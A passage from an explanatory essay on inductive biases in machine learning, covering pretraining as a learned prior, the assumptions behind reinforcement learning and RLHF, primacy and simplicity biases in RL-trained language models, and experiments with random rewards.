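*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) turned the cipher test into a benchmark that varies the shift and uses both English words and nonsense. It notes that decoding takes the same abilities in every case. A gap in a model's scores between versions is therefore a sign of what the model has seen before. GPT-4 and o1 date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of their gaps may not carry over to newer models.

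### Pretraining as a learned prior

A linear model shows one way in which pretraining acts as an inductive bias in later training. Take the training set that contained only a red circle and a blue square, from which the model learned to rely mostly on colour. Now suppose that pretraining has already given the model some weight on shape:

| Starting weights (colour, shape) | Weights after training | Output for a red square |
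|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.8, meaning "circle" |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.15, 0.55) | −0.1, meaning "square" |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1, meaning "square" |

The two labelled pictures are the same in every row. All three models fit them perfectly, and how they classify the red square depends only on their starting weights. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, so pretraining has the same effect here as a very small penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. This is only an approximation in a deep network, because changing the weights also changes the features it computes.

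When a developer fine-tunes the whole pretrained network, pretraining acts as a preference bias, since enough new data can move the weights anywhere. If the developer instead freezes the network and trains only a classifier on top of it, pretraining acts as a restriction. If the frozen network represents red and blue flowers identically, no classifier can separate them, however many labelled flowers it is trained on. In practice, the restriction is rarely so complete. In the rotation test of Xiao and colleagues, the classifier still beat guessing, partly because they took its inputs from a layer before the one where they applied the contrastive loss.

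Goyal and Bengio expect a good prior to help most when a new task has few examples, and a prior's flaws to show most on very large datasets. The results for o1 suggest that a learned prior can persist through a good deal of later training. But OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume that it included a lot of next-word prediction.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, try to measure such a prior directly. They gave random strings of letters to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and recorded the probability each model assigned to every cipher shift from 0 to 25. Random strings contain no hidden message, so any consistent preference for certain shifts must come from the model. They estimated this preference by, in effect, averaging the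 log odds over many strings. Each model had a different, clearly uneven prior. Since the method uses only a model's outputs, it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of any later training.

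## What reinforcement learning assumes

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a reward instead of the correct output. The designer doesn't need to know the right action for every situation, but has to decide what to reward, how much later rewards count and what the learner can observe. The learner has to come across good behaviour by itself. These assumptions differ from those behind labels but aren't obviously weaker.

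### The return and the policy-gradient update

At step t the learner observes a state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ and receives a reward Rₜ₊₁. Its goal is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. The learner's policy π, which sets the probability of each action, depends on weights θ. The simplest *policy-gradient* method changes the weights after each action by

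α Gₜ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ),

where α is a step size. The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, so an action followed by a return of 10 gets ten times the push of the same action followed by a return of 1.

Adding up rewards assumes that a single number can rank all outcomes. If a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses 5 for each vase it breaks, six parcels and a broken vase are worth as much as one parcel and no damage. The update also maximises the average return, so a guaranteed return of 100 is worth the same as an even chance of 200 or nothing. Even a well-chosen reward may fit several goals equally well during training, which can lead to *goal misgeneralisation*.

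The discount factor γ sets how much delayed rewards count. Suppose the learner can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after a delay of 30 steps. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 0.42 now, so the optimal choice is to take the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 7.4, so the optimal choice in the same environment is to wait.

The policy depends only on the state Sₜ, so the state has to contain whatever the learner needs to choose an action. A single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a policy given one frame at a time must treat a ball going left and a ball going right the same way.

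Finally, the method assumes that exploration will reach good behaviour often enough to reinforce it, because each update uses only actions the learner took. If the only reward comes after 20 correct choices in a row between two doors, a learner that picks at random reaches it about once in a million attempts. Until then, every return is zero, and so is every update.

### Replacing hand-set assumptions with learned ones

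Designers often tune these assumptions to a particular set of tasks. DQN, a 2015 agent that learned many Atari video games with the same settings, relied on several such choices, and later agents copied them. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could learn them instead. (AlphaZero, which had improved on an earlier Go program by dropping Go-specific knowledge, was part of the inspiration.)

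DQN used *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. This keeps the updates at a similar size in every game, but it can change the goal. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. A route with one 200-point ghost beats a route with three pellets by 200 to 30, but after clipping the pellet route wins by 3 to 1. The paper's agent trained with clipping ate pellets and did not chase ghosts. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) notes that in most of these games clipping makes an agent optimise the frequency of rewards, not their sum.

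The learned alternative, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns. The network predicts each return G as (G − μ)/σ, which keeps updates at a reasonable size without changing which outcomes are better. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its unnormalised predictions stay the same.

Hessel and colleagues first tried the learned components on toy problems. In one, the agent starts in the middle of a row of nine positions. Each step left gives a reward of −1, each step right gives a reward that grows towards the right, and reaching the right-hand end adds a bonus of 9. Agents with a fixed discount γ did best when it was between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that adjusted its own discount started at 0.95, learned to lower it and did about as well as the best fixed setting. In other toy problems, PopArt handled rewards of very different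 sizes, and an agent that learned how long to repeat each action did very well where the best fixed number was hard to guess.

They then trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, and swapped one learned component at a time for the standard choice:

| Standard choice on Atari | Learned replacement | Which did better on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Clip rewards to between −1 and 1 | PopArt | Clipping, clearly |
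| Fixed, tuned discount | Discount adjusted during training | Learned, slightly |
| Repeat every action four times | Agent chooses how long to repeat, up to six times | Standard, slightly |
| Shrink frames to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stack four | Full-size colour frames and a network with memory | Learned |

Simply removing an assumption often worked badly. Agents trained on raw, unscaled rewards did very poorly, and so did agents without a discount, even though the experimenters measured the undiscounted score. The undiscounted agent did, however, beat well-known specialised agents at bowling. The learned discounts varied a lot between games. In some, the agent came to look about 1,000 steps ahead, while in others its horizon shrank during training, so no single discount would have suited them all.

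For the last test, they moved the fully learned agent and the agent with all the standard choices to 28 simulated control tasks, such as moving a jointed body, without further tuning. The learned agent did much better on average and was rarely worse on any task. It also did better on average than an older agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, though the older agent did better on a few.

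This is good evidence that choices tuned for Atari transferred poorly, but it doesn't show which choices were responsible. Clipping couldn't have changed the goal in the control tasks, because their rewards already lie between 0 and 1. The observations weren't images either. The most likely explanations are the fixed discount, the fixed action repeats and any effect of PopArt's rescaling, but Hessel and colleagues compared only the two complete agents on the new tasks. The learned agent also depended on hand-set choices, since they had picked its learning rate on Atari.

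The 2019 paper plots learning curves without summary scores. For numbers one has to go to a different agent, which learned all 57 games at once with a single network. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, report these median scores:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
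|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Here PopArt on the original rewards easily outperforms clipping alone, the opposite of the 2019 result, probably because the games now share one network. Clipping evens out the size of individual rewards but not their frequency, so games with frequent rewards still dominate the updates.

Later researchers went further and tried to train general-purpose agents to learn how to adapt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, a 2023 agent that trained on a vast pool of simulated tasks and could then adapt to new ones within a few attempts. Its designers didn't have to build in a strategy for each task, but they built the pool and used a program that scored each task and kept those above a threshold for training. Much of AdA's bias therefore comes from its training tasks, as a language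 model's comes from its pretraining text.

### Why early successes reinforce themselves

The policy-gradient update also introduces a bias, whatever the reward and the discount. Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B, which both always earn a reward of 1. It starts at 50–50, with one adjustable preference per action and a step size of 1. If it tries A first, the update raises the probability of A to 73%, and a second try of A raises it to 82%. B is just as good, but the learner now tries it less often. Across many runs, the learner favours A and B equally often, but within each run it comes to favour one of them. Subtracting the average reward from the return, as most practical methods do in some form, removes the effect here because the update becomes zero.

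It doesn't help with a second effect. On average, the update changes the preference for an action in proportion to

π(action) × (its reward − the average reward).

If action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 1, a learner that starts at 50–50 shifts towards B by 0.125 per step. A learner that already chooses A 99% of the time shifts by only 0.005, about 25 times more slowly. The learner is therefore slow to adopt good behaviour that it rarely tries.

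Agents that store and reuse their experience have another reason to favour early experience, which is that they train on it more often. Suppose that at each step an agent stores one new experience and trains on one stored experience chosen at random. After 100,000 steps, it has trained on its first experience about 12 times on average, but on one from the halfway point only about 0.7 times. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents overfit to early experience and then ignored useful later evidence, a tendency it called the *primacy bias*. Periodically resetting part of the network, so that it learned afresh from the stored data, consistently improved results on Atari games and control tasks.

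The cause is less certain. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more recent work has moved away from early overfitting and towards measurable changes inside the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input. *Inductive biases and generalisation for deep reinforcement learning*, an Oxford thesis, points to changes in the training data. These continue as the policy improves, even if the environment stays the same, and the thesis argues that they can bias training towards worse solutions.

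### Primacy bias in language models

Developers now use RL to train language models on problems with checkable answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per problem, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, but only 8% if it solves it 1% of the time.

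In this setting, the "early experience" is pretraining. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models rely too much on what they learned in pretraining, so they improve on problems they can already solve but make little progress on harder ones. The study measured *coverage* by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a Pass@1 of 2% but a Pass@128 of 92%, so coverage reflects abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

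The first experiments used handwritten digits, so that the pretraining could be controlled. The most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the least common in the pretraining data. The networks were then trained further with GRPO, with a reward for naming the right digit. Coverage fell in the pretrained networks but not in networks that started from random weights. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage fell again as the network forgot the common ones. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

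Nguyen and colleagues tested how far RL had moved several publicly released language models from their starting points. If training changes a network only slightly, a linear approximation around the starting weights should predict its new outputs. They measured the mismatch between the predicted and actual outputs by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the four RL-trained models it was between 0.04 and 0.13, so the approximation was close. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly reuses existing features instead of learning new ones.

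They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems sorted by how often it solved them. Its accuracy on the training problems rose clearly for the easy groups and hardly at all for the hard ones. The effect on coverage was different. The table gives Pass@128 on three sets of test problems after 512 training steps:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
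|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
| All | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |
| Easy only | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |
| Hard only | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |

Training on easy problems reduced coverage on all three sets. Training on hard problems mostly avoided this loss, but it raised coverage over the starting model by at most about one point, and coverage fell slightly on Minerva. I read this as evidence that training on hard problems preserves coverage, but only weak evidence that it extends it.

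The evidence for new abilities comes from a longer run of 2,048 steps. Overall coverage fell, but coverage of problems that the starting model had never solved kept rising when the training problems were hard. Some rise is expected because these problems were selected for a score of zero and can't get worse, but training on all problems raised it much less. The link to pretraining is also less direct than with the digits, because nobody outside Qwen's developer knows how often each kind of problem appeared in the model's pretraining data, so Nguyen and colleagues used the model's accuracy as a stand-in.

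### A simplicity bias towards common reasoning

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, derive a similar effect mathematically. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network of steps, some of which the pretrained model takes often and others very rarely. A chain of reasoning is *hard* if it uses at least one rare step and *easy* otherwise. Deciding whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 only requires comparing the digits from left to right, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires doing the sums, which is the rarer step in their example.

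They prove that several standard RL methods, including GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, eventually push the probability of every hard chain towards zero. The argument goes as follows:

1. Where an easy and a hard chain part ways, the easy step leads to a correct answer on more questions, so it has the higher expected reward.
2. The easy step also starts out more probable, so it gets more of the reinforcement.
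3. Each update therefore lowers the ratio of the hard step's probability to the easy step's, which makes the next update more lopsided still.

In practice, the model then becomes unable to solve questions that require chains of reasoning the pretrained model rarely produces. This is a simplicity bias only if "simple" means common in the pretrained model's outputs, rather than short or compressible.

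Bu and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first rejects chains that the model already produces with high probability, so that training concentrates on less likely ones. The second is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They tried both in a small simulation with two tasks, training only on the first task. The table gives the percentage of chains that reached the right end point.

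| Method | Easy chains, task 1 | Hard chains, task 1 | All valid chains, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 21.1% |
| REINFORCE (plain policy gradient) | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| With rejection | 49.6% | 17.4% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 55.9% |

With the remedies, the model can still produce the hard chains and do the untrained task, but about a third of its chains on task 1 are invalid, compared with 2% under the plain policy gradient.

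It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models, and Bu and colleagues warn against applying it to them directly. An important simplification is that the policy in their model sees only the current step, not the question it is answering. If the easy chain solves 80% of questions and the hard chain 20%, such a policy does best by always choosing the easy one. Its collapse is therefore optimal in this setting, and is partly a result of leaving the question out of the state. A language model reads the question, so it could in principle learn when to use the hard chain. The proof also assumes exact average gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a limited number of sampled answers.

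### What bootstrapping adds

The policy-gradient update at the start of this section uses the whole return, so the learner has to wait until the episode ends. Many algorithms avoid the wait by also learning a *value function* v(S), an estimate of the return from state S. They can then replace the full return with

Rₜ₊₁ + γ v(Sₜ₊₁),

the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Putting a current estimate in place of the rewards still to come is called *bootstrapping*, the term Brunskill (2026) uses in *Lecture 3*, part of a Stanford course on RL.

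A standard textbook example, which Machado uses in his lectures at the University of Alberta, shows the assumption this adds. A learner observes eight episodes without discounting. One starts in state A, moves to B with no reward and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six end with a reward of 1. B led to a reward in six of eight visits, so its value is 3/4. What is the value of A?

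Averaging full returns gives A a value of 0, because the only episode through A earned nothing. Bootstrapping gives it 3/4, because A led to B and B is worth 3/4. If the state contains everything that affects the future (the *Markov* property), 3/4 is the better estimate, since how the learner got to B makes no difference and the zero return was bad luck. But if A and B are rooms and a door locks behind anyone who comes from A, visits to B from A differ from other visits, and 0 may be right. Averaging full returns doesn't need the Markov property, as Stanford University (2018) notes in earlier slides for the course, but it needs every episode to end.

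A pure policy-gradient learner chooses its actions from the state alone, so information missing from the state limits how well it can do. But it learns from actual returns, and its updates are correct on average for a policy with that limited view. A bootstrapping learner learns partly from its own value estimates, so its updates can be wrong even on average. If it overestimates the next state's value by 10 and γ is 0.9, its target is too high by 9, and the error then spreads to earlier states. However, its targets are usually less noisy, and it can learn before an episode ends.

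Using a value function doesn't always add this assumption. Many policy-gradient methods subtract v(Sₜ) from the full return only to reduce noise. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and so

Σ π(a | S) ∇ log π(a | S) = ∇ Σ π(a | S) = 0.

Hessel and colleagues' Atari agents used a value function both as a baseline to subtract from the return and for bootstrapping. Among the methods for language models, PPO typically trains a separate network to estimate values, while GRPO compares answers with each other and needs no such network.

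## Does learning from feedback carry a weaker built-in bias?

The designer of a reinforcement learner has to choose the reward, the discount and what the learner can observe. Even so, it can seem that learning from feedback builds in less than learning from labels does. The argument has three premises:

1. A label gives the learner the correct output, while a reward only scores the output that the learner tried.
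2. Feedback therefore leaves the form of the solution open.
3. A method that leaves the form of the solution open has a weaker inductive bias.

The description of labels and rewards is accurate, and there is good evidence that feedback can lead to solutions nobody would have demonstrated. But a signal that leaves the choice of solution open does not imply a weak bias, because something else must then determine which solution is learned.

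### How much information a reward carries

Suppose a learner must choose among 1,000 actions, exactly one of which is right, and has no reason to favour any of them. A label identifies the right action, which gives the learner log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. Trying one action and seeing its reward gives only 0.011 bits on average, because the attempt nearly always fails and a failure rules out just one action. A learner that never repeats a failed action needs about 500 attempts on average. With only two actions, a label and a reward each give 1 bit.

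More generally, if a learner succeeds with probability p, one pass/fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Chance of success | Information in one pass/fail result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A learner that is bad at a task therefore gets very little from each reward. (The same happens once it nearly always succeeds, but by then it has less to learn.)

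By comparison, a demonstration consisting of a 500-token written answer, with each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to 500 × log₂ 50,000, or about 7,800 bits. A learner that succeeds 10% of the time would need more than 16,000 pass/fail results to receive as much information.

That ceiling is far too high for a pretrained model, because it assumes that every token is equally likely. If the model already gives each token in the demonstration a probability of 1/4, the demonstration carries 2 bits per token, or 1,000 in all, and many of those bits concern wording rather than the solution. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives another reason why the number of tokens can greatly overstate the amount of reusable information. In on-policy distillation, a model writes an answer and a stronger model supplies a training signal for every token of it.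 Two positions in the answer can call for nearly the same change to the weights, and some changes reflect only the quirks of that one answer.

Rewards can also carry more than 1 bit. A score from 1 to 100 carries up to 6.6 bits. A learner also doesn't need every bit it could collect. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats information as a means to reward, so an agent has to weigh what it takes to gather a piece of information against how much that information helps it earn reward. A robot that only needs to know which of two doors is open needs 1 bit, however complicated the building is. These corrections narrow the gap, but it remains wide for long answers with a pass/fail reward.

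### What AlphaZero did without

The Go program AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in all three games and beat a world-champion program in each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all strong chess and shogi programs before AlphaZero had combined a standard search method with hand-made, game-specific rules of thumb.

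AlphaZero is the best evidence that feedback leaves the solution open. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Training only to copy human moves would have penalised a move that no human player chose, even if it was better. Self-play therefore removed a bias, the assumption that good moves look like those of strong human players.

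AlphaZero kept other built-in assumptions. The rules gave it a perfect simulator, which it needed both to produce games and to search ahead, and the result of each game was an exact measure of success. Its convolutional network suits Go, where a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can attack from the far side of the board. The 2017 paper describes chess and shogi as arguably less suited to the architecture.

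Each of AlphaZero's three networks learned only its own game, so the one trained on chess cannot play Go well. But all three shared an architecture, a search method and a way of producing training games. *Learning to Play* suggests that the networks' structure may itself contain something useful for learning in general. If so, part of AlphaZero's success came from a well-chosen bias.

### Assumptions in the reward and the environment

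In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a field. Building in such knowledge helps at first but later limits progress. He recommends building in only methods that let a system discover structure for itself.

His examples don't favour rewards over labels, though. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and learning played little part in it. The successes he cites in speech recognition and computer vision came from statistical methods and deep networks trained on large datasets, not from agents that learned from rewards. He also says modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. He argues for replacing hand-written knowledge with data and computing power, which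 a developer can do with either rewards or labels.

Silver and Sutton argue for feedback more directly. A system that imitates people may copy their mistakes along with their skills. In their example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physics problem with Newtonian mechanics, and it would have had to test its ideas against the world to move beyond that. But if an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent still can't learn strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded* rewards, which measure the results of an action. For a health assistant, these might be the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels.

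A designer who uses grounded rewards still has to choose them. Suppose one training plan lowers the user's heart rate by five beats a minute but shortens their sleep by half an hour, and another changes neither. The measurements don't determine which plan should get the higher reward, and weighting the same signals differently produces a different assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network combine the signals according to the user's goals, with corrections from the user, but that network needs its own inductive bias.

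They also acknowledge that RL did best in simulators with a single, precisely defined reward, and did not carry over to open-ended problems where the reward is unclear. Even their example from mathematics, AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from about 100,000 human proofs before it produced 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

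### Why an open signal doesn't imply a weak bias

Consider rules that assign one of four outputs to each of three inputs. There are 4³ = 64 such rules, so identifying one takes 6 bits. Three labels, one for each input, supply all 6 bits and leave only one possible rule. Suppose instead that a learner tries one output for each input and fails all three times. Three outputs remain possible for each input, which leaves 3³ = 27 rules, and the learner still lacks log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. If training stops there, which of the 27 rules the learner settles on depends on its bias.

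The bias therefore had more influence on which rule was learned when the signal was weaker. The weaker signal didn't change the bias's strength, since both learners could have the same hypothesis space and the same ranking of rules.

With enough attempts, the feedback learner would also find the right rule, provided its policy keeps trying new outputs, which depends on its bias. The best argument for feedback is that a simulator can supply practically unlimited attempts, as AlphaZero's did. But that is an advantage in the quantity of data, and a learner with unlimited labels would also need its bias less.

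Labels also do not fully determine what a network learns, since networks trained on the same ImageNet categories could rely on either texture or shape.

Another argument for feedback concerns researchers' assumptions about a learner rather than the learner's own inductive bias. Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, a post from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's AI control blog, is about how to get AI systems to do what people want. Many researchers hoped that unsupervised learning would give systems the same concepts people use, so that people could state goals in those terms. Christiano recommends assuming only that developers can train systems to do well on tasks where they can score performance, without strong assumptions about internal representations.

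Christiano's example is a system that learns to recognise scenes containing people. If it trains on human labels, he expects more capable versions to come closer to the labels a person would give, including that person's errors. He advises against counting on the system to work out which scenes "really" contain people. This is sensible advice about planning under uncertainty, and he presents it as a point about research method. It doesn't support the claim that rewards involve a weaker bias than labels, because he explicitly counts supervised learning as a kind of "reinforcement". A researcher's decision to assume little about a network's concepts also doesn't change which concepts the network forms.

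### Whether RL takes a language model beyond its starting point

If feedback left a language model free to find any solution, RL should teach it to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, and tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus a few others. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they measured coverage by Pass@k.

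The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (Pass@256) gradually fell.

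To see how both can happen, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but average Pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%.

To check whether the original models were just guessing more luckily, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original and trained models each solved 25 of these. At least one answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the problems the original model solved and 23 of those the trained model solved. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

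They conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the original model, and found that they were among the kinds of answer the original model tended to write. This test used only two problems, so the Pass@k curves are stronger evidence.

The starting policy is technically a preference bias, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice, it can act almost like a restriction, because rewards cannot reinforce a solution that the model hardly ever writes.

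By contrast, a distilled model of the same size, trained on written solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its own starting model at every number of attempts. That fits the information count, since a written solution supplies a target for every token. But the distilled model also learned from a teacher that could already solve the problems, while the RL model had only a program that checked its final answers. DeepSeek-R1 had itself acquired much of its skill through RL.

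These findings don't establish a limit on RL in general. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained for longer could overtake the original models. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, while adding a small KL penalty made Pass@128 much worse. When they made the trained model's answers more varied, the gap shrank but didn't close. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view for curriculum training. The longer run on hard problems by Nguyen and colleagues also gives that view some support. The models in the 2025 study were small by current standards, so its results may not carry over to the largest training runs.

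### Gains from random rewards

A reward that is unrelated to the answer carries no information about which answers are right. If a model improves anyway, the improvement must come from its bias. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. They kept the training method, GRPO, and changed only the reward:

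| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those that match the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

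The incorrect reward can carry some information, since a wrong answer can be close to the right one and follow from mostly sound reasoning. The random reward is pure noise, and it nearly always failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, whose pretraining had been different.

One cause was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code in its answers. Before any RL, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only the lower figure fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

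If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59%. That is roughly half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too. Shao and colleagues mention that training can also reduce repetition. When they made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training.

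How can random rewards strengthen a habit at all? Because GRPO scores answers relative to each other, random rewards should push an answer up as often as down. But GRPO also uses *clipping*, which stops reinforcing or discouraging a token once its probability has moved too far from where it was when the model wrote the answer. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction:

- A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08 before reaching the limit. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops an increase, but it does stop a decrease at 0.72.
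- For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping stops increases at 0.012 and decreases at 0.008.

Random pushes therefore favour tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 training steps, though individual runs sometimes rose or fell by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the effect to clipping and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

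Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the random-reward test, adds one that rewards only wrong answers, and attributes unreliable results to contaminated data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers through which such rewards bring out memorised answers. Its tests assume that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked. This presupposes part of what the paper sets out to explain, because a model can also get a question right by switching to a better method. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its own training data did not overlap with the model's, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

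Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baseline, arguing that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. The Python result partly supports this objection, since a single sentence in the prompt produced 70% of the gain from random rewards.

These explanations differ on what pretraining left in the model, which may be a method or memorised answers, but none of them attributes it to the random reward. Correct rewards did add something, because they had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the use of code also rose at first and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning.

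### Rewards learned from people

For many tasks no program can check the answer, so developers ask people to judge it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model is trained by supervised learning, with people's choices as the labels, so all the assumptions about labels in supervised learning apply to it. If people mostly chose the longer answer because it was more complete, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length.

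The usual formula adds an assumption about preferences themselves. Each answer gets a single score r, and

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose three people rank three answers. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so training on those scores doesn't steer the model towards any of them, although each person had a clear favourite.

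Watching what people do, instead of asking them, runs into a problem like the one in the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee every morning. At least three accounts fit:

- The person prefers tea and chooses well.
- The person prefers coffee and always chooses badly.
- The person has no preference and follows a habit.

All three predict the same choice every morning, so observing more mornings can't tell them apart. Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses badly might answer badly too. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because "always picks the best option" and "always picks the worst option" are about equally simple, and both are simpler than a true account of a person who has habits, lapses and changes of mind.

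The designer therefore has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. The formula above assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, which rules out the person who always chooses badly. A few assumptions of this kind may be enough, since people produce a lot of behaviour to learn from. But the formula's assumption would lead a learner to conclude that a smoker who is trying to quit wants cigarettes. If the designer corrects this by treating smoking as a mistake, the learner's estimate of what the smoker wants depends partly on the designer's opinion.

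## How the strength of a bias affects generalisation outside the training distribution

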